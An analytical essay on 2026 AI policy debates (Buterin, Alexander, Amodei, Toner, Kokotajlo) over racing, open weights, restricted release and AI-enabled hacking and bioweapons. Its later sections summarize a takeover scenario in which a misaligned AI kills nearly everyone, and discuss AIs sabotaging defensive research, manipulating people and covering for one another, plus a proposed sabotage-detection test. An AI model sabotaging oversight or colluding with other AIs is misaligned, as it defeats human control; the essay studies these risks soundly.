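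### The argument over Plan C (November 2026)

In autumn 2026, Scott Alexander, whom Buterin has counted among his five greatest heroes since he was a teenager, revived the idea of winning a race in order to make AI safe. Some people were urging employees of leading AI companies to "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA). Employees who believed their company was recklessly building a technology that could end the world were to resign, then explain their fears to the media and governments. Alexander argued against SURA and wanted to leave room for what he called Plan C.

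Buterin summarizes the plan in *Contra Scott on SURA*. Companies that take safety seriously would first race to widen their lead over those that do not. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they would pause together and focus entirely on making one AI safe. They would release it at the last possible moment before the others catch up.

Buterin sees little practical difference between Plan C and the openly nationalist case for winning the AI race. In both, the reasoning is that powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good people, so we should build it first. His objection comes from Alexander, who had earlier written that logical debate is an asymmetric weapon because it works better for people who are right. Violence works equally well for everyone, so good people who rely on it can win only by coincidence. Plan C has the same defect, since any group that believes itself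 responsible can follow it. Buterin adds that in an ordinary conflict both sides may have good reason to think they are right, and a side that shows no mercy may destroy something just as valuable as what it defends.

Buterin also has practical objections to Plan C. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he doubts that developers can count on aligning a very powerful system, separating its capabilities from its safety properties, or staying in control during a race. If several groups follow the plan, each may come to see the others' speed or weaker safeguards as a threat. Groups protecting a lead also have an incentive to keep secrets and trust fewer and fewer people.

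These are serious objections to Plan C as a first choice, but Alexander does not offer it as one. He still supports a global pause, which he calls Plan A, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, a critique of Alexander published several weeks before Buterin's. Buterin's soft pause would also be global, so he and Alexander are closer than the tone of Buterin's essay suggests. They disagree about what to do if governments will not agree to stop.

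For employees who find the work too dangerous, EconoTimes reports, Buterin suggests SURA, work devoted entirely to social benefit, or leaving the field with dignity. A supporter of Plan C can object that resignations leave the decisions to people who worry less. Buterin's best answer is that Plan C speeds up the race it is supposed to make safe. The choice depends largely on whether the leading companies would stop and use their lead to work on safety while rivals gained on them, and nobody has yet had to make that decision. Buterin says he has only medium confidence in his view.

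### Open-weight laboratories and the transparent sandbox

Buterin's distrust of the leading companies helps explain his sympathy for laboratories in China and elsewhere that release open weights. Critics call these laboratories "distillation attackers", accusing them of training their models on the outputs of stronger closed ones. Buterin has a hard time taking the label seriously.

Buterin is concerned partly with fairness. Even if AI proves only as important as the industrial revolution, he writes, countries outside Europe learned in the nineteenth century what it means to lack industry when one's opponents have it. He does not want a small group in one country to decide who gets second-class treatment this time. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports that he also doubts whether national plans to share the wealth from AI would give people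 elsewhere any legally binding claim to it. He argues that open weights reduce the closed laboratories' advantage and give more people access to defensive tools.

This is hard to reconcile with what he wrote in 2023. If open models reduce the leaders' advantage, they help keep many AIs in balance, and he had called that balance unstable. Open weights could still be valuable before any AI is superintelligent, but that is also when human misuse matters most, and attackers can use a released model too.

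Buterin also considers in the essay how he would approach AI safety if he worried more about superintelligence and were more opposed to open weights. His "transparent sandbox" appears to be part of that hypothetical approach. EconoTimes describes it as physically splitting a model's weights across jurisdictions, which makes it harder for one organization to control all of them.

One way to do this would be to split the model between countries, since a language model computes each word in stages. A data centre in one country could run the first stages and send the intermediate result to another country for the rest. A thief would have to break into every site to get the whole model, and a host that objected to some use could refuse to run its part. But the model would be slow. If each word required a round trip of a fifth of a second between continents, a single conversation could produce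 at most five words a second, although the sites could serve many conversations at once.

An arrangement like this is much closer to weight security and access controls than to open weights, because nobody can download the model and the hosts can decide who uses it. Buterin seems willing to accept strict control if no single company or country holds it, as with the three signatures for AI chips. The protection depends on the hosts being independent, so splitting the weights achieves little if one government can pressure all of them.

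### The unpublished cryptographic weaknesses (December 2026)

In early December, a dispute about secrecy reached Buterin's own field. US government agencies and eight large companies, including Apple, Cloudflare and Google, urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography (Mowshowitz, *AI #197*, 2026). Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (2026) traces the warnings to findings by OpenAI and Anthropic. These findings are separate from some cryptographic papers Anthropic has released, and the two companies told the US government about them first. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) names no algorithms, and they are withholding their methods. Buterin wants them to publish the weaknesses, or at least name the algorithms.

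There is a good case for keeping the methods secret while people replace vulnerable systems. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved up their own switch to the newer standards, but only to the first half of 2027. Even naming the algorithm would help attackers, who could then point their own AI at it, knowing there was something to find. Defenders can do a good deal without the name, because they are advised to move to the newer standards in any case.

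Still, an organization with thousands of systems cannot replace them all at once and would like to know which to replace first. Governments can learn more in private. Britain's cybersecurity agency received a briefing from the United States and confirmed that the discovery is new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). A confidential briefing is less useful to a project like Ethereum, whose developers and users around the world have to agree on changes in public.

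Secrecy also encouraged rumours. Some people said AI had "cracked" encryption, which Mowshowitz believes is wrong, and others now call the coverage overblown. Cloudflare's chief executive said there are worse things than breaking RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. The public cannot judge between these accounts without knowing what the companies found.

The companies can keep the weaknesses secret only while few others have models that could find them. Mowshowitz warned that some of AI's discoveries could have terrifying consequences, especially if closed American models did not have a large lead. An open model of similar ability would let defenders everywhere find out which algorithms to replace, but attackers could find out just as soon.

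## The case for safeguards and restricted access, and where the two sides part

The main argument for restricting access is that nobody can take back a model's weights after releasing them. If a company runs a model on its own servers and learns that customers are using it to break into hospitals, it can close their accounts, add a filter or withdraw the model. After an open release it can do none of these things, and users can train away the model's refusals. An unnecessary restriction also does harm, because defenders go without a useful tool, but the company can lift it. So when nobody knows how dangerous a model is, restricting it first seems safer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has long argued that developers lose control of a model as soon as they publish its weights, according to The Next Web.

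Defences are also slow to build. Amodei worries most about biology, where capable models may let people quickly turn a virus into a weapon using easily obtained materials. Protecting the public would take years even if the work went as well as Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid vaccines. Buterin's air filters would also take a long time to deploy, because someone has to install them in millions of buildings. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) sees a similar danger in computer security. He wrote in *AI #192*, at the end of October, that there had been no major damage because security testers had carried out most of the important recent hacks, but that the world was on "borrowed time".

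### Anthropic's position and the industry letter

The argument became a public quarrel in July 2026, after Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, performed nearly as well as the best American models. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers in Washington about powerful open models. Two days later, OpenAI joined Microsoft, Nvidia, Google, Meta and more than a hundred others in signing an open letter against restricting them. Anthropic did not sign, and some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business.

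Amodei rejected the accusation on 27 July, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported. He wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and he called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He saw little point in banning American businesses from using Chinese open models, because legitimate American businesses are not the ones likely to misuse them. He wants the United States to keep advanced chips from China and to act against companies that train models on the outputs of American ones on an industrial scale. His main proposal against misuse is mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. Testers would look for dangerous skills in hacking and biology and for signs of misalignment. He thinks the testing would have to be global and include China.

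He does not spell out what should happen to a model that fails. A company can sell a closed model with a dangerous skill behind filters and monitoring, but an open model cannot rely on either, so the same test could let the closed model through and stop the open one. Scott Alexander found the statement ambiguous for a related reason. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten in August, he noted that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking skills within a year. Amodei hopes that new training methods can make open models safer. Until they do, a strict pass mark would effectively ban the strongest open models, though companies could still release weaker ones.

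Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) accepts that a release is hard to reverse. Its signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that a small number of closed models creates a few points of failure that outsiders cannot inspect. Both sides have money at stake. Closed laboratories benefit when governments worry about open models, while Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on.

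In *Restrictive AI cyber policy*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) makes the argument about defenders in more detail. Defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power and can check their own software before they release it. Attackers can already retrain open models for hacking, and they are unlikely to rely on closed ones because a company's staff may catch them. Restricting a closed model therefore mostly takes it away from defenders. Saxe still wants companies to monitor their customers and respond quickly to abuse. He admits that stronger American open models would help attackers, but he thinks it is more dangerous for companies in democracies to let Chinese models run commands on their servers.

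Saxe expects defenders to adopt AI quickly because they are already losing. His own list of neglected problems makes this doubtful, since it includes administrators' login pages open to the whole internet, accounts without a second login step, and old software with known flaws. Organizations have known how to fix these problems for years, and a better model will not protect those that ignore what it finds.

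### How much AI helps attackers

The most direct evidence on biology is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks. This counts against the fear that a chatbot can turn anyone into a competent virologist, but a trial of this size can easily miss a modest effect, and the models dated from mid-2025. The trial also did not test how much AI helps people with years of laboratory training, who can already do the manual work and may lack only a piece of knowledge.

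Anthropic has since become more cautious about its own models. Its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treated the model as having reached the lower of the company's two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which covers existing weapons. In November, Anthropic judged that a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. A company uses such classifications to decide which safeguards a model needs, and it may reasonably err on the side of caution. The Opus 5.5 classification therefore doesn't contradict the trial, and it is weaker evidence than the trial of what people can actually do in a laboratory.

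A second trial could settle much of this if it used current models without their refusals and included trained biologists as well as novices. If the people with AI did much better than those without it, supporters of open weights would struggle to defend releasing such models before the biological defences exist. If a larger trial again found little difference, Amodei would have less reason to expect that attackers will have the advantage.

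For hacking, the evidence comes mostly from what has happened since powerful models spread. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking skill. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whose publication Interconnects AI signed the industry letter, wrote in the autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the model had leaked in April. He pointed to GLM-5.3, an open model that he considers equally capable, and saw little sign of unusual harm more than a month after its release.

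The PHP flaws and a series of other security emergencies followed. On 30 October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but said he was nervous about it. He conceded that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for a change that will force the software industry to work differently, at great expense. He also described an experiment in which the research organization Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computer of any Firefox user who opened it. An attacker would still have to get people to visit the site, and Lambert stressed that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack.

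Lambert's comparison has a weakness. GLM-5.3 came out roughly five months after Anthropic announced Mythos, and defenders had spent that time using strong closed models to look for software flaws. An open release of Mythos in April would have come before anyone had searched software in this way. The quiet weeks after GLM-5.3 show that a delayed release was tolerable, which someone who favours delay could also have predicted, but they are much weaker evidence about an immediate one.

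Lambert is right, though, that people who warn about open models are making a prediction that could prove false. If models like GLM-5.3 stay available for a year or two and nobody uses them to cripple an important service, those people should lower their estimate of the danger. If investigators traced several large attacks to open models, that would be strong evidence for the warnings. Tracing will be difficult, since someone who runs a private copy leaves no record with the developer.

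### Whether restriction buys useful time

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start. It expected similar capabilities to spread soon to people who would not use them safely. Through Project Glasswing, announced on 7 April 2026, it let selected organizations use the model to find and fix flaws in their software, but kept the weights private. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

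Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence that month in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not establish a clear practical gain in finding them. An attacker needs a working exploit, while a defender mainly needs to find the flaw and repair it, and uses an exploit chiefly to prove that the flaw is serious. If Epoch AI is right, there was good reason to keep Mythos from attackers, but the defenders chosen for Glasswing may have gained less from it than the publicity suggested.

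A head start helps defenders more when owners patch quickly. Suppose open models match a restricted one after six months, and defenders learn of the flaws at the start of that period. If owners patch half of the remaining vulnerable systems every two months, an eighth are still vulnerable when attackers get the open model. If owners need six months to patch half, then half are still vulnerable at that point. The table gives the same calculation for other delays.

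| Time to patch half of the remaining systems | Vulnerable after 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 35% | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| 6 months | 71% | 50% | 25% |

The result depends only on the length of the delay divided by the time it takes to patch half the systems, so patching twice as fast protects as many systems as doubling the delay. But some owners never install updates. If they run a tenth of the systems, about 21% of all systems are still vulnerable after six months and 11% after a year, even with the faster patching, and no delay brings the figure below 10%. Only replacing those owners' systems, or putting some barrier around them, will help.

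Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board when it tried to dismiss Sam Altman, had already combined delay with defence in April 2025, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She observes that the best model costs more to train every year, while the cost of matching any given model falls quickly. Governments might keep track of the few companies that can afford to train the best models, but helping a novice attack a power grid takes a fixed level of skill, and a model with that skill may run on a gaming computer a couple of years after the first one appears. She compares this to a world in which a bomb needs less and less uranium, until the authorities have to watch everyone who owns a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of it.

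Toner concludes that trying to restrict a dangerous capability forever would be both oppressive and futile. She calls the period between its first appearance and its spread an "adaptation buffer". During it, governments can help power and water operators prepare, expand screening of synthetic DNA orders and stockpile protective equipment. She supports limited restrictions because they lengthen the buffer, and she wants better forecasts of dangerous capabilities so that this work can start earlier. An earlier paper, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), likewise called adaptation a "crucial complement" to changing what AI systems can do. Toner's proposal helps explain the patching calculation, because a delay does little good if owners don't use it. She admits that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very fast and several threats arrive within a few years.

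Alexander would rather wait for a warning before restricting open weights. He is neutral about them for now because he values AI that belongs to its user. He thinks the public dislikes preparing for disasters but reacts strongly, and sometimes too strongly, once one has begun. If criminals do billions of dollars of damage with an open model, he expects governments to ban such models long before the internet collapses. He reasons similarly about bioterrorism. Most bioterrorists are bad at it, and the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks that Wikipedia lists is zero. AI will make them twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and a small attack should be enough to cause a panic.

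Alexander himself raises the best objection, which is that attempts are so rare and progress so fast that a large attack might become possible before any small one happens. Another problem is that a ban would stop new releases but could not remove the copies people already had, including the one that helped the attacker. Waiting is therefore much more reasonable for hacking, where owners can keep patching, than for pathogens. Alexander does point out that the danger is limited because someone who downloads a model usually lacks the computing power to build a better one.

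The Glasswing organizations could provide much of the missing evidence by publishing how many serious flaws they found and how quickly users installed the fixes. If the number of vulnerable systems fell sharply before GLM-5.3 arrived, opponents of restriction would have to admit that the delay prevented harm. If it barely changed, supporters would have to show what a few more months could achieve. The PHP flaws are only one case, but they suggest that the head start left important software unprotected.

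### Whether defence would hold against superintelligence

Buterin proposed the soft pause in *d/acc* because he worried that superintelligent AI might arrive before the defences did. He gave another answer to this problem in July 2025, after Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published the scenario *AI 2027*. In its darker ending, the United States races China, and the leading AI turns out to be misaligned. In mid-2030 the AI releases a dozen biological weapons that spread silently, sets them off with a chemical spray and kills almost everyone.

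In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) expected AI to develop more slowly than the scenario does but accepted its pace for the sake of argument. He objected that, in the scenario, the leading AI gains almost unlimited power while everyone else's defences hardly improve, even though medicine has cured cancer and ageing by 2029. He reasoned that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories and solar panels by 2030, the second strongest can put sensors and filters in buildings.

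Buterin estimated that cleaner air would cut the spread of a disease by a factor of 4, immediate quarantine by 3 and a stronger immune response by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. He concluded that such measures could stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. But if each case would otherwise infect 18 people, a common upper estimate for measles, an 18-fold reduction means each case still infects one person, so the outbreak neither grows nor shrinks. Buterin's range was a reduction of 10 to 20 times, and at the lower end each case would still infect 1.8 people, though he thought much larger reductions were possible. He also argued that an AI in a comfortable position might not risk an attack that could partly fail.

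None of this works if the AI controls the people who run local security, hacks all their systems at once or persuades everyone that defence is unnecessary. To counter persuasion, Buterin wants people to have a personal AI that is loyal to them and nearly as capable as the one trying to manipulate them. If there is too little time to equip everyone, he would start with politicians, officials and others who make important decisions.

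Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replied that in the scenario nobody learns how to make an AI loyal, so a personal AI would be no more trustworthy than the one it is supposed to check. By the time of the attack, the leading companies would also have bought, joined or crushed their rivals. Kokotajlo feared that even a six-month lead would be too large for a friendly AI to overcome. He would be more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of the frontier and at least one of them had an AI that shared human values. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's post, Abram Demski added that AIs would be designing the defences, so a hostile group of them could sabotage any defence that stood in their way.

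Tom Davidson, in the same discussion, was less pessimistic. He argued that an AI would need years to build the factories and machines for a takeover, so a friendly rival six months behind might still be in time. He suggested that human experts could list promising defences themselves and become suspicious if the AI kept missing good ideas. Kokotajlo doubted that the experts would agree on what the omissions meant. If defensive AI keeps pace with harmful AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked, where was the AI that could talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged?

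Much depends on whether a second, trustworthy AI exists and how far behind it is. Alexander puts the best open models about six months behind the closed ones, which Kokotajlo would probably consider too far and Davidson close enough. Releasing a capable model's weights can spread it widely without making it trustworthy. This is a serious gap in Buterin's answer, and he grants that alignment research is still worth doing. Toner does not claim that adaptation would work against a takeover, either.

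Kokotajlo and Buterin both think that planning for a single dominant AI is dangerous and that hostility to open source can make things worse. Buterin also doesn't want to speed up the most advanced models just because they are open. The two disagree about how much protection can replace enforcement. Buterin prefers to "armor the sheep" rather than hunt the wolves. Kokotajlo replies that people deal with murder by catching murderers, because they can't make everyone impossible to kill.

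Buterin said his arguments become stronger the longer superintelligence takes, but recent progress has been fast. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, he contrasts the chatbots of 2024 with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #193* that Anthropic, in its filing for a public share sale, warned that it may "imminently" reach what it defines as dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. This makes Buterin's confidence in defences that take years to install harder to sustain.

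Researchers could test part of the disagreement by asking a powerful model to sabotage defensive research and a weaker one to catch it. If the weaker model reliably caught the sabotage, even when the tricks were new, Kokotajlo would have less reason to think that a six-month lead is decisive. If models from different companies readily covered for one another, having many AIs would offer much less protection than Buterin hopes.

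### Who can be trusted with the gate

Even if restriction is necessary, someone has to decide who gets access. Narayanan and Kapoor, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. The companies at that chokepoint also have security problems. In October, Mowshowitz reported that testers had got into Anthropic's internal messaging system through flaws in other companies' software. This is a reason to doubt any plan that needs a model's weights to stay secret for years, although getting into a messaging system is not the same as stealing weights.

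Commercial pressure is another difficulty. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who considers the need for AI defences the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models, but adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. A company that earns money from stronger models will find the argument convenient, so appeals to defence can end up supporting the race that Buterin wants to slow.

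Mandatory testing would take some of these decisions away from the companies, and Buterin supports rules that make AI laboratories more transparent. But testing before release would not cover a model that nobody plans to release. Amodei thinks the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret for its army and security services. Buterin's worry about military exemptions applies to democracies too. His distrust of central authority is quite persuasive here, because governments would be enforcing rules against a danger they are likely to create themselves.

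A few years of experience could change minds. If independent auditors found that companies admitted defenders from many countries on fair terms, refused only dangerous requests and kept their model weights secure, Buterin's objection to ordinary access controls would be much weaker. If thieves took the weights of a leading closed model, or a government had its political opponents cut off from one, defenders would have good reason to want models that nobody could take away from them.
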